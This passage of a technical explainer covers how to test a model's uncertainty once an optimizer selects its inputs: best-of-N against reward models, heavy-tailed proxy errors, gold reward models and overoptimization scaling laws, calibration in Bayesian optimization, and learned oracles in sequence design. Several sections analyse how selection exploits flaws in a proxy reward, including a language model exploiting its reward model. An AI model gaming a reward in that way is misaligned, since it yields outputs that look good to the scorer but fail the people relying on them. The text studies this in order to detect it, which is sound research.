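where E[R] is the average true reward of all answers. It compares the answers the proxy likes best with a random answer, and a negative value means that they are worse. In the example above, the excess is −0.49 for the top 1% but +0.36 for the top 10%, where good answers outnumber the worthless ones. An evaluator therefore has to choose τ to suit the N that people will use.

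A lemma in the paper gives the relation between the two. If two proxies have the same curve Q except in the top fraction δ, and true rewards lie between 0 and 1, their results differ by at most

1 − (1 − δ)^N ≤ Nδ

A defect in the top 1/10,000 of scores can change a best-of-N result by at most 1% of the reward range at N = 100, but by up to 63% at N = 10,000. In general, a defect in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on the result until N approaches 1/δ. Even a smoothly rising best-of-N curve therefore cannot rule out a collapse at larger N. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating beyond the number of answers tested.

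### Why the shape of the errors matters

Whether a proxy's top scores are trustworthy depends on how often it makes very large errors. Suppose the score is the true reward plus an independent error, half the answers are correct (reward 1) and half are wrong (reward 0). For an answer with score s, the odds of being correct are

p(s − 1) / p(s)

where p is the density of the errors. A correct answer needs an error of s − 1 to reach that score, and a wrong one needs an error of s. These are the chances that an answer is correct for three error distributions, each with a scale of 1:

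| Score | Bell-shaped errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

If errors are Gaussian, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a very high score is strong evidence of a correct answer. Laplace errors become rarer by the same factor with each unit of size, so beyond some point a higher score is no stronger as evidence. Student's t errors have heavy tails, so an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99, and a very high score is almost no evidence that the answer is correct.

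Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with up to N = 512 candidates. In their main set of 54 settings, accuracy never rose and then fell with bell-shaped or Laplace errors, but it did with the four heaviest-tailed distributions at every tested correlation between score and reward. A higher correlation only delayed the downturn. With the heaviest tails, the best N rose from 12 to 32 as the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.95. A t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom showed no downturn by N = 512, although the theory predicts one eventually.

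Bell-shaped errors are unsafe if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. The highest scores then come mostly from bad answers, because their scores vary more. In one such simulation, best-of-N ended up worse than choosing at random. In another, its results began to get worse as N increased, even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### Reward models on mathematics and code

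In a test with real answers, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem and to each of 1,319 easier problems. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question visible and once without it. With the question visible, none of the reward models showed a statistically clear decline.

One model, Tulu-3 8B, failed on MATH-500 when given only the answers. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 0.06 lower at N = 256 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.09). The model's tail excess for the top 1% was +0.054 with the question and −0.031 without it.

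In a further check, the researchers replaced the question with the words "[Question omitted]" and kept the usual chat format. The top-1% excess was +0.049 and there was no clear decline. This makes it doubtful that the earlier version failed because a reward model cannot judge an answer without the question. That version put the answer in place of the user's message, and this unusual format may have contributed to the failure.

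They then used public data with 32 answers per prompt from four language models, scored by 13 reward models on five tasks, which gives 65 pairs of task and reward model. The tail excess of the top four answers was negative in only six pairs, all of them on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. In one pair, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 0.059 lower at N = 32. In four others, a single random answer was better than any selection, and accuracy fell by up to 0.171 by N = 32.

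Ordinary tests also revealed these failures. In all six pairs, the reward model's accuracy at ranking two answers was between 39% and 54%, which is close to chance or worse. Low ranking accuracy was almost as good as tail excess at predicting where limiting N would help (AUROC 0.972 against 0.983). The experiment is good evidence that tail failures were rare for these models at N = 32. It provides little evidence about a reward model with excellent average accuracy and a defect in its top 0.1%, because 32 answers per prompt seldom include one in that range.

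The failures also depended on which language model wrote the answers. On code, one reward model had a tail excess of +0.130 for answers by Llama-3-8B and −0.127 for answers by Claude 3 Haiku. Here too, an evaluator therefore needs labelled answers from each language model.

### Calibration on benchmark comparisons

Most tests of reward-model uncertainty use fixed pairs of answers rather than answers an optimizer has chosen. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four ways of adding uncertainty to a reward model, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Each model gives a probability that people prefer the first of two answers, with lower and upper bounds. On RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, every method had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 for the two model sizes examined, and the error of the bounds was below 0.01.

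The bound error measures only how far the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds would have zero error. The paper therefore also ranks models by a score that rewards confident correct answers and penalizes confident wrong ones. No method was consistently best, and the choice of method mattered less than the size of the underlying model and whether it had already learned to judge answers.

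RewardBench comparisons were fixed in advance, and their answers weren't found by optimizing against the reward models under test. At best they resemble selection at N = 2, where about 2% of winners come from the top 1% of scores. A model could have an ECE of 0.01 on these comparisons and still be wrong about most of the answers it selects at N = 256. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out optimization to study the uncertainty estimates separately from the complications of training. That is a reasonable way to compare methods, but the results can't support a claim that an uncertainty estimate will prevent a language model from exploiting its reward model, which is one of the estimates' intended uses.

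### Does calibration help Bayesian optimization?

Bayesian optimization fits a probabilistic surrogate to the points measured so far, uses the surrogate's predictions and uncertainty to choose the next point, measures that point and repeats. A common rule picks the point with the greatest expected improvement over the best value found. If the surrogate is overconfident, the search may never visit the region that contains the best point.

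*Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) shows this on a one-dimensional test function. A Gaussian process starting from three points got stuck near 0.2, while the true minimum lay between 0.6 and 0.9. The paper's method used the results to detect that the intervals were too narrow, widened them and found the minimum.

The method recalibrates after every measurement. For any sequence of points, even one an adversary picks, the gap between the stated and observed frequency after T steps is at most (1 + η)/(ηT), where η is a step size. With η = 1 and 25 steps, the bound is 0.08. But the bound applies to the average over all the points in a run, so the intervals could still miss the true value at the one point the user finally chooses.

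On seven more test functions, recalibration clearly sped up the search on three, slowed it down on one, and made little difference on the other three. Each experiment had only five repetitions. To their credit, Deshpande and colleagues measured calibration at the points the optimizer chose, before the surrogate was updated with the results.

In *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023) ran 1,000 searches with each of four surrogates and found much less benefit. Regret here is the gap between the best point found and the true optimum. Calibration error is the average squared difference between stated and observed frequencies, measured after training on 100 random points.

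| Surrogate | Calibration error | Regret | Correlation between the two | Regret with recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.003 | 0.0013 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| Ensemble | 0.004 | 0.0022 | 0.07 | 0.0038 |
| Random forest | 0.005 | 0.032 | −0.04 | 0.040 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 0.089 | 0.561 | −0.23 | 0.586 |

Across all four surrogates, better calibration seemed to go with better results (correlation 0.28), but within each type of surrogate that relation disappeared or reversed. The overall correlation arose because the mean-field network was badly calibrated and also guided the search poorly, with a higher regret than random guessing (0.301).

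Foldager and colleagues also multiplied each surrogate's standard deviations by a constant. Small changes did little harm, but regret rose quickly once calibration error exceeded about 0.08. On this squared scale, 0.08 means a typical gap of 28 percentage points, so regret rose quickly only when miscalibration was quite severe. At the same calibration error, overconfident surrogates did better than underconfident ones, possibly because very high uncertainty makes the search almost random.

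Part of the disagreement may come from how much data the searches started with. Foldager and colleagues gave each search ten initial points and 90 further steps, while Deshpande and colleagues used three initial points and 25 steps on their seven additional functions. An earlier version of that work, *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2023), varied the number of initial points on the one-dimensional function. Recalibration gave the better search in 80% of runs with three or four initial points, but only 40% with seven or ten. Each setting had only five runs, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that calibration matters most when an early mistake can keep the search away from the best region.

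The two groups also measured different things. Foldager and colleagues assessed calibration on 1,000 random test points, most of which no optimizer would choose. Their results are strong evidence that calibration on random points poorly predicts how well a search will go, but they don't show that calibration at the chosen points is unimportant. Foldager and colleagues themselves suggest that a large random test set may be the wrong way to measure calibration for Bayesian optimization.

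Calibration is hard to measure at the points an optimizer chooses because a search yields so few of them. With 25 independent points, the observed frequency for a stated 50% has a standard error of ten percentage points. Foldager and colleagues warn that recalibrating on so little data can make a good model worse.

### The feedback problem

A correction based on the chosen points also changes which points the optimizer will choose next. Suppose an optimizer ranks candidates by their prediction minus twice the stated standard deviation σ, and there are three kinds of candidate:

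| Candidate | Prediction | σ | Score | Score with σ × 5 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 8.5 | 0.4 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 4 | 6 |

The optimizer picks point A. An evaluator measures it, finds an error of 5 where the model's σ was 1, and multiplies every σ by 5. The uncertainty is now right for A, but the optimizer switches to point B, where the error is 6.5 and the corrected σ is only 2. The uncertainty is wrong again, and the result at B is worse than the result at A (2 instead of 5).

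Measuring B and rescaling σ again, to 16.25 times its original values, leads the optimizer to C. The model's prediction for C is exactly right, but its σ there is now 3.25. Each label was accurate and each correction fitted the candidate it came from, but none gave a calibrated σ for the candidate chosen next.

An uncertainty penalty therefore creates a new proxy that needs its own test. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran such a test with answers from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. They trained a network to reproduce the internal features of a reward model on typical answers. Where the network reproduces them badly, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of the network's error from the reward. They then measured accuracy up to N = 512, first on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems like those the network had trained on, and then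 on harder mathematics and general reasoning problems:

| Questions | Selection by | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Reward minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Reward | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Reward minus penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward minus penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |

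The penalty improved the selected answers on all three sets at the values of N tested. Accuracy still fell from its peak on every set, most of all on the reasoning problems furthest from the network's training data, so the new score also has weaknesses among the answers it rates highest. The penalty has no natural unit, and these results can't show whether it is calibrated.

### Labelling the selected points

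The most direct test is to run the optimizer and label what it selects:

1. Fix the whole system, including the proxy, the uncertainty estimate, any penalty and the search method.
2. Choose several levels of optimization, such as N = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. For other optimizers, the level could be the number of search steps or, for designed proteins, the λ in the sampling formula. The highest level should be at least as strong as the one people will use.
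3. Run the search many times at each level, on separate prompts or design problems, and record the prediction and interval for each winner.
4. Obtain true values for the winners, from whatever oracle is available.
5. For each level, plot the average prediction, the average true value, the interval coverage and the z-RMS.

The test requires few labels, which helps because labelling a candidate usually takes far more work than scoring it. To find and check the best of 10,000 candidates, an evaluator scores all 10,000 but labels only one. With 200 prompts and five levels, an evaluator needs at most 1,000 labels.

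If labels are cheap, as they are for mathematics problems with known answers, labelling a whole pool gives every level at once. Sort the K candidates for a prompt from lowest to highest score, and let r_j be the true reward of the one in place j. The expected reward of the best of N candidates drawn from this pool is

Σ_{j=N}^{K} r_j · C(j−1, N−1) / C(K, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that candidate j is drawn and all the others drawn rank below it. Replacing r_j with 1 when the interval contains the true value, and 0 when it does not, gives the interval coverage at each N. But this takes 51,200 labels for 200 prompts with 256 candidates each, and it cannot go beyond N = 256.

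The plot can show two problems. In the web-page example, the average prediction rises with the number of options while the true value stays flat. The growing gap is the optimizer's curse, and shrinking the predictions could correct it without changing the choice. If the true value falls, as it did for Yu and colleagues on GSM8K, selecting by the proxy is producing worse choices, and the remedy is a lower N or a better proxy. A plot of the gap alone would not distinguish these problems.

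The number of independent searches limits how precisely interval coverage can be estimated. If the true coverage is 80%, a hundred winners from separate problems give an estimate to within about eight percentage points, at 95% confidence. When the winners all come from one search, they may all result from the same flaw in the model and provide little more information than a single winner.

After any change to the system, the evaluator has to rerun the searches and label the new winners. The old labels are still useful for training and for checking whether the previous flaw is gone. But the final measurement should come from problems that weren't used to choose the penalty or the recalibration.

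## Substitutes for ground truth where optimization leads

Labelling the inputs an optimizer selects requires their true values, but a strong optimizer mostly finds inputs that nobody has measured. Researchers therefore often train a second model, called an oracle, and treat its predictions as the truth. *Design-Bench* (2022), a collection of design tasks, trains its oracle on a larger dataset than the optimizer is given, one that includes better designs. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (Rimon, Janmohamed and colleagues, November 2026) still used this arrangement for two of its three tasks.

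The extra data give the oracle an advantage, but both models usually learn from the same kind of measurements, and neither may have any near the winner, so they can make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 equally good web pages, the winner's estimate is 2.51 standard errors too high on average, and its 95% interval contains the true value only 8% of the time. Suppose the oracle's errors are as large as the errors in those estimates and have a correlation of 0.9 with them. The oracle then overrates the winner by 0.9 × 2.51 = 2.26 standard errors on average. Measured against the oracle, the winner's estimate is only 0.25 standard errors too high on average, and its interval contains the oracle's value almost every time, so coverage appears to be nearly 100% instead of 8%.

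### Twelve design methods and their judges

Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) tested how much comparisons between design methods depend on the oracle in *Overconfident Oracles*. They trained 12 methods for designing biological sequences, each with eight random seeds, and took 128 designs from every run. They ranked the methods by the highest oracle score among each run's 128 designs, averaged over the eight runs.

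The two tasks were UTR and GFP. In the UTR task, the goal is to find 50-letter genetic sequences that attract many ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines. It has 280,000 measured examples. In the GFP task, the goal is to find bright versions of a fluorescent protein. It has 51,715 measured examples, all within 15 mutations of the natural protein.

First, they retrained one oracle, a Transformer network for GFP, with five random seeds. Then they compared it with two published oracles that have different architectures, TAPE and ESM-1b. These are the ranks of six of the methods on GFP, with the share of their designs that passed a set of biophysical checks:

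| Design method | Rank under the Transformer, five seeds | Rank under TAPE | Rank under ESM-1b | Designs passing the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BootGen | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 3 | over 85% |
| MINs | 3, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 8 | over 85% |
| CbAS | 5, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3 | 5 | over 85% |
| GFN-AL | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 1 | 5.5% |
| CMA-ES | 11, 11, 12, 11, 11 | 11 | 12 | none |
| BO-qEI | 12, 12, 11, 12, 12 | 12 | 2 | none |

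Three different methods ranked first when only the oracle's random seed changed. The seed mostly affected the order of the top methods, and the same four methods always ranked in the last four places. Changing the oracle's architecture could alter the ranking much more. The ranking from the Transformer oracle has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from TAPE but only 0.13 with the one from ESM-1b.

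Nearly all of that disagreement comes from GFN-AL and BO-qEI. Without them, the correlation between the Transformer and ESM-1b is 0.81. The designs from these two methods were unlike the measured proteins, judging by checks of whether properties such as molecular weight and predicted stability fell within the middle 99% of the values in the dataset.

Agreement between seeds can mislead too. On the UTR task, CMA-ES ranked anywhere from second to eighth, but BootGen came first under all five oracles. Fewer than 30% of BootGen's designs passed the checks for that task, and Surana and colleagues conclude that it exploits a weakness the oracles share. (The checks measure resemblance to known sequences, so failing them doesn't prove that a design wouldn't work.)

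They also measured the oracles' errors directly. TAPE was trained on GFP sequences with up to three mutations, and was reasonably accurate on those but poor on sequences with more. The other two oracles were inaccurate even on sequences from their training data. On the UTR task, an oracle gave sequences made entirely of A or entirely of T scores of 0.78 and 0.86, above the dataset's highest score of 0.73. The true values of these sequences are unknown, because the dataset covers only about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ of the possible sequences.

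A similar oracle can be checked against known values in TFBind-8, which contains the measured binding strength of all 65,536 DNA sequences of length eight. After training on 1% of these sequences, the oracle made larger errors on the other 99%. The errors were especially large for the weakest binders and for the strongest, which are the ones an optimizer looks for.

A good overall score can hide this weakness. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between a GFP oracle's predictions and held-out measurements. But GFP brightness falls into two clusters, with about 40% of the proteins dim and 60% bright. An oracle that separated the clusters perfectly, but gave every protein within a cluster the same score, would have a rank correlation of

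√(3 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.85

Surana and colleagues suspect that GFP oracles do something like this. An oracle of that kind couldn't help anyone choose between two bright proteins.

### Agreement between oracles

Another approach is to check designs with models that were not used in the search. *AutoNovo* (Shor and Venugopalan, 2026) describes this as a one-way test, because disagreement often means that a design exploits one model, but agreement does not guarantee that the design will work.

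They used three models that predict how accessible DNA is in one type of human cell. On 100 starting sequences, the models' scores had correlations of about 0.73 to 0.81 with each other. Optimization largely broke that relation. Here are two programs that designed sequences using a model called BPNet, with a second model, ChromBPNet, as the outside check (lower scores are better):

| Design program | BPNet score | ChromBPNet score |
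|---|---|---|
| Ledidi, an existing program | −40.9 | −10.0 |
| Gradient memory, a new program | −61.2 | −9.1 |

The new program improved the BPNet score by half, but its sequences scored slightly worse on ChromBPNet. Much better ChromBPNet scores were possible, since sequences designed for that model reached −74.9.

A model is no longer an independent check on results once it has been used to select them. An AI system wrote and revised Shor and Venugopalan's new programs, and in some searches it favoured programs whose BPNet designs also scored well on ChromBPNet. One program from such a search scored −11.1 on ChromBPNet, better than both programs in the table, but it had been selected partly using ChromBPNet.

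Checks are more informative when their errors have different causes. *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026) rescores designs with structure predictors that did not guide the search. It also rescores protein binders with Rosetta, a physics-based program.

In *Multi-Objective Protein Optimization via Modular Diffusion Steering* (2026), the researchers expected their oracle to become unreliable far from a reference protein, so they subtracted a penalty for each mutation beyond the fourth or eighth. The penalty is a sensible way to keep a search close to the data, but it makes the oracle useless for testing calibration further out, because the "true" values there depend on a penalty the researchers chose.

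### Gold reward models

Research on language models has its own version of the learned oracle. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which served to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score. For best-of-N selection, it followed

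R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d² is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection moves the answers from the language model's usual ones. For best-of-N, d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N. The gold score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

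Human labels for so many measurements would have been very expensive. The gold model can provide as many labels as needed at any optimization strength, so the design suits studies of how a proxy's failures depend on its size, its data and how strongly it is optimized against.

The gold model cannot show at what N people would begin to dislike the answers. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated, in which case the gold model could miss flaws that a person would notice. A rising gold score may therefore reflect errors that the proxy and gold model share, although a falling one shows that the proxy has stopped tracking the gold model. Gao and colleagues also note that human labels can differ from what people want, as when labellers choose an answer that only appears to match their intent.

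The design is still in use. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, built from a different family of language models. They found that the gain in gold reward grows roughly like

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes roughly log M, stronger optimization brings no further gain, and ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only about 2.3. Using different model families probably removes some shared errors, but the gap between the gold model and people remains. The same is true of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which uses GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard.

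### Realism against certainty

Other substitutes offer more certainty about the truth, usually by making the problem smaller or simpler:

| Source of true values | How far to trust them | What good calibration would support |
|---|---|---|
| Fully measured landscape | Up to experimental error | A claim about real designs within a small space |
| Closed-form function | Exactly | A claim about problems with the same structure |
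| Simulator | As far as it matches reality | A claim about predicting the simulator |
| Automatic checker | Exactly, for what it checks | A claim about passing the check |
| New laboratory or human labels | Up to measurement error or misjudgement | A claim about the designs themselves |

With a fully measured landscape such as TFBind-8, an evaluator can look up the value of every sequence the optimizer selects, but the search space is small. Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues (2024) add in *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms* that nobody can fully verify such a database without repeating the experiment.

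When a landscape is only partly measured, fewer designs have labels as optimization gets stronger. For a test on virus proteins, Fannjiang and colleagues obtained designs with known values by filtering 990,000 labelled sequences to match the distribution of designs. They got several thousand designs per trial at the weakest optimization setting and fewer than ten at the strongest.

Another option is to let the optimizer choose only among inputs that already have labels. *Uncertainty estimation affects predictor selection and its calibration improves materials optimization* (2026) does this with three datasets of 88 to 542 alloys and reports that calibration sped up the search in eight of nine cases. But according to the results figure's caption, the searches with and without calibration were identical in two of those eight. An optimizer limited to these alloys also never reaches the unfamiliar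 inputs that matter most here.

Closed-form functions have the opposite strengths. Stanton and colleagues propose Ehrlich functions, which score a sequence by how much of certain motifs it contains. A motif is a pattern of letters with set spacing, and the score is the product of the fractions of each motif present. With two four-letter motifs, a sequence that has three letters of the first and all of the second scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Certain pairs of neighbouring letters are forbidden, much as some proteins can't be made in the laboratory, but the maximum score of 1 is always possible. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (2024) adds a response function that changes how partial matches count.

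The evaluator knows the exact value of these functions for any sequence, however far the optimizer goes, and each evaluation takes very little computation. On one of the harder problems, a standard genetic algorithm failed after more than 500 million evaluations. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses the functions to test a conformal method. Poor calibration on them would be a reason to doubt a method, but good calibration would be little evidence that a particular model of antibody binding is well calibrated. The original functions also leave out measurement noise.

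Simulators are closer to real applications. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization*, trained surrogates to predict the drag of aircraft wing sections and checked the optimized shapes with a flow simulation. One search minimized predicted drag, and the other minimized the upper end of a 90% interval. The table gives the average reduction in drag over five searches, in units of 0.0001 of the drag coefficient:

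| Starting shape | Prediction only: predicted | Prediction only: simulated | With uncertainty: predicted | With uncertainty: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinnest | 22.6 | 12.7 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Medium | 19.8 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Thickest | 92.9 | 65.4 | 91.6 | 87.5 |

The plain surrogate's average error was about 1 unit on ordinary test shapes but between 4.5 and 27.5 units on its own optimized shapes. Using the uncertainty reduced the error in all three cases and led to better shapes, which is good evidence that the uncertainty was useful in the regions the optimizer reached.

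The simulator also has errors, and an optimizer may exploit them too. Stanton and colleagues note that some simulations give good scores to trivial solutions that nobody would want. In *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026), the oracle is a docking program, which estimates how well a molecule fits a protein. The surrogate's predictions correlated strongly with docking scores on held-out molecules and less consistently on molecules from its own search, but neither result shows whether the molecules bind to the protein.

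Automatic checkers avoid this problem when passing the check is the whole goal, as with a mathematics problem that has one known answer. Software tests are weaker because a program can pass them and still fail on other inputs, and strong optimization may find such programs.

New laboratory or human labels are the only substitute in the table that measures the finished design against its intended use, but they are noisy. If a model's σ is right for the true value and the laboratory adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.75σ, the z-RMS will be √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25. The model will look overconfident unless the evaluator subtracts the noise variance, which repeated measurements can estimate.

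### How many labels a claim needs

If an evaluator checks the winners of n independent searches and finds no failures, such as true values below the model's stated lower bound, the true failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, or about 3/n when n is large. This is the bound used earlier for error-free thresholds.

Supporting a claim that at most 1% of winners fail therefore takes about 300 checks with no failures. It takes more if some winners do fail:

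| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Checks needed to support 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 |

The evaluator has to fix n in advance, since adding checks until the bound looks good would invalidate the bound. It is also wise to plan for more than 300 checks, because a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% satisfies the claim but has only a 22% chance of passing 300 checks without a failure.

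An imperfect oracle weakens the result further. If it detects only half of the failures among the winners, 300 checks with no detected failures support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate, instead of 1%. Errors that the oracle shares with the proxy lower the detection rate, and measuring that rate requires better labels than the oracle provides.

The 300 checks apply to only one optimization strength. Winners at N = 256 come from a different part of the proxy's range than winners at N = 16, so they need a new sample. For bounds at five strengths to all hold with 95% confidence, each strength needs about 460 checks without a failure, or 2,300 in all. Nine designs without a failure, about as many designs as Fannjiang and colleagues had per trial at their strongest setting, would only support an upper bound of 28% on the failure rate.

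Searching sometimes takes longer than computing the labels. A full set of simulations for one of Yang and colleagues' wing sections took about 0.2 hours, so labeling 300 would take about 60 hours. Each surrogate-based search took 7.7 hours, so 300 independent searches would take about 2,300 hours.

When true labels are scarce, an oracle that is easier to run can still help estimate an average. An evaluator could score 1,000 winners with the oracle, measure a random 50 of them in the laboratory, and add the average difference (measurement minus oracle score) to the oracle's average for all 1,000. This corrects the oracle's bias on average, whatever caused it. It helps much less with rare failures, because a sample of 50 will often contain none.

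### Questions for a published claim

Five questions help to judge a claim that a model's uncertainty is trustworthy under optimization. The answers here are for Yang and colleagues' wing sections:

1. Which inputs does the calibration figure describe? The 90% intervals covered 89.5% of true values on held-out shapes from the original dataset. The evidence on optimized shapes consists mainly of prediction errors and plots that compare those errors with the interval widths.
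2. How did the researchers choose the inputs? They held out part of the dataset for the coverage test. For the optimized shapes, an evolutionary search looked for low values of the interval's upper end.
3. What supplied the labels? A flow simulation did, so the results don't include differences between the simulation and a real wing.
4. How many independent labels were there? Five searches from each of three starting shapes give 15 final winners. Even if none had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 18%.
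5. How strong was the optimization, compared with the intended use? Each search ran for 50 rounds with 32 candidates per round. An engineer who plans to run 5,000 rounds, or to use another search method, would need to label new winners.
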